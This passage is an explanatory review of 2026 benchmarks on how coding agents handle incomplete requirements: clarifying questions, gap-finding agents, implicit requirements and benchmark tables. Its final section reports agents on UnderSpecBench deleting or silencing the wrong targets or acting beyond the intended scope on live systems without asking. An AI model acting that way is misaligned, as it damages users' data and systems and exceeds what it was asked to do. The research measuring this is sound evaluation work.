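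When the agents could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its result on complete reports, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. These percentages include bugs that the agents could have fixed without asking, so they overstate how much of the loss from incomplete reports the questions recovered. The simulated user could also name the files to change, which the complete reports may not have included. The headline gain of "up to 74%" is relative, so it could mean a rise from 23% to 40%.

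Qwen 3 Coder is the clearest case of a model not using an answer. After the user told it which files to change, it searched the code for them anyway. It fixed 52% of the bugs with this information and 55% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

*Ask or Assume?* (March 2026) tested whether it helps to have a separate agent look for missing information. On a version of SWE-bench Verified with incomplete task descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 61.2% of the tasks with one agent and 69.4% with the second agent added. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about OpenAI's Codex, gives the results for the other conditions and for a second model.

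| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, no questions | 54.8% | Not given |
| Incomplete, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Incomplete, second agent looks for gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete | 70.4% | 72.8% |

Claude's score fell by 15.6 points when information was missing. The single agent recovered 6.4 of those points (41%), and the pair recovered 14.6 (94%). Both setups used the same model and tasks, so the single agent's main problem was probably not an inability to use answers. Some of the pair's gain may come from having a second agent review the work.

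The method helped much less in the October 2026 tests of CONTRA, which used ClarifyCodeBench's tasks. Its average recall there was 24%, compared with 19% for direct prompting. Both the models and the tasks differed, so the reason is unclear. The gap that remained after asking was also much larger on other benchmarks. Trinh and colleagues report that, in the first half of 2026, agents passed 80–90% of HiL-Bench's tasks with full information but about 30% at best when they had to ask. On AM-Bench, the estimated success rates with answers were less than half the rate on complete tasks.

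### Agents that learn the requirement but don't implement it

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents on 480 tasks in 12 programming languages. In each task, the agent builds a whole software project from a short request. The requests average 276 tokens, while the full requirement documents average 6,764. The agent can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and the user can reply only with prewritten answers. Coverage in the table is the share of hidden requirements that the agent's questions revealed.

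| Model, in Claude Code | Coverage | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 38.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 21.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 27.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.3% | 0.8% |

Even the best models passed fewer than 40% of the tests after learning about 70% of the requirements. No model passed every test on more than 13 of the 480 projects.

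Across the six models, coverage and passed tests correlate at 0.95, or 0.89 without MiniMax. A benchmark that ranked these models by their questions would put them in nearly the same order as their passed tests. But stronger models may be better at both asking and coding. To test whether learning more leads to better code, researchers have to keep the model the same and change something else, as Peng and colleagues did with GLM-5.1 on 50 smaller projects.

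| Setup | Coverage | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, up to 16 questions | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| Up to 8 questions | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| Up to 24 questions | 71.4% | 34.4% |
| A different model as the simulated user | 75.2% | 27.4% |
| OpenHands instead of Claude Code | 72.0% | 28.4% |
| Example tests supplied as ready-to-run files | 61.2% | 61.8% |

Going from 8 to 16 questions helped a lot, so the answers matter. Beyond that, setups with higher coverage did no better, and some did much worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that the extra turns mostly brought redundant or unmatched replies and gave the agent more to fit together.

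The example tests produced the largest gain, adding 24 points while coverage fell slightly. In the standard setup, the agent could get the same examples by asking, but it then had to turn them into tests itself. With the test files, it could run its program at once and see where it had gone wrong. The gain extended to tests it hadn't seen. For someone using a coding agent, a few runnable examples may therefore help more than a longer series of questions.

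Peng and colleagues also tested giving the agent every answer at the start. Four of the six models did worse with the short request and all the answers than with the complete document. This result, from much larger programs, supports Fang and colleagues' explanation that scattered answers are harder to use than a well-organized description.

### Requirements that agents have to work out alone

A developer who reports a bug may not be around to answer questions, and some requirements are implied by the existing code. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) tests how well agents find such requirements without a user to ask. The benchmark has 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 Python and Java projects, with the original requests unchanged. GPT-5.4 helped extract an average of 4.53 implicit requirements per task from the code, the discussion and the developers' solution, and two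 of the researchers reviewed them.

In one task, the user reports that importing a tab-separated file strips spaces from the ends of the text even when the option to strip them is off. The implicit requirement is that the fix should not change how comma-separated files are imported.

Six models in three harnesses solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. For each failed run, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the earliest stage where the agent went wrong, and its answers matched people's judgment in 46 of 50 cases.

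| Earliest failure | Share of all runs, by model and harness |
|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 24.5–46.0% |
| Planning | 5.5–17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4–37.4% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that finding implicit requirements is the main bottleneck. This is plausible, but attributing each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong favors that result. If an agent misses a requirement and also writes faulty code, the failure counts only as a misunderstanding, even though the run would still have failed without it. Some of the requirements came from the developers' solution, so an agent might have had no way to learn them without asking.

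The breakdown shows that agents with similar pass rates can fail for different reasons. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, Codex solved 40.5% of the tasks and Claude Code 39.3%. Codex failed in 26.4% of its runs because it misunderstood requirements and in 23.9% because of coding errors. For Claude Code, the figures were 40.5% and 7.4%, so better questions would probably help it more than Codex.

It is less clear whether agents that cover more of the reference material write better code. Zhou and colleagues also measured how much of the reference plan appeared in each agent's work.

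| Harness | Right location | Right approach | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79.7% | 64.5% | 32.8% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 49.0% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode | 43.8% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

OpenCode covered by far the least of the plan but solved slightly more tasks than the others. The judge model scores the record of a run, so an agent that writes little about its intentions may score low even when it understands the task. Coverage scores like these can help explain a failure, but running the code is a much better way to check whether it is correct.

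### Acting on the wrong thing

A wrong guess on a live system can delete someone's data. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* presents UnderSpecBench, a July 2026 benchmark with 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting an old branch of code or silencing an alert. Each task comes in 32 wordings that vary in how clearly they state the action and the target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without anyone's approval. A program compared the system before and after to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or gone beyond the intended scope.

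| Harness and model | Did only what was intended | Wrong target or too broad | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a violation rate of 55.8–67.8%, which counts only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the rate is 27.0–46.3%.

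DeepSeek V4 had the most correct results and also the most harmful ones, because it nearly always acted. It would rank first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

Asking more questions did not always reduce mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but its rate of harmful actions stayed at about 32% and its rate of correct actions fell by ten percentage points. It seems to have often asked when it would otherwise have acted correctly or stopped, and to have kept guessing when it was wrong. Nobody answered the questions, so some of those runs might have succeeded if someone had replied.

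The agents had the most trouble with vague targets. When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which they acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one".

The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked the most, raised its rate of questions only from 42.0% to 47.1%. An agent that weighed the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question would ask much more often when a mistake could take down a live system.
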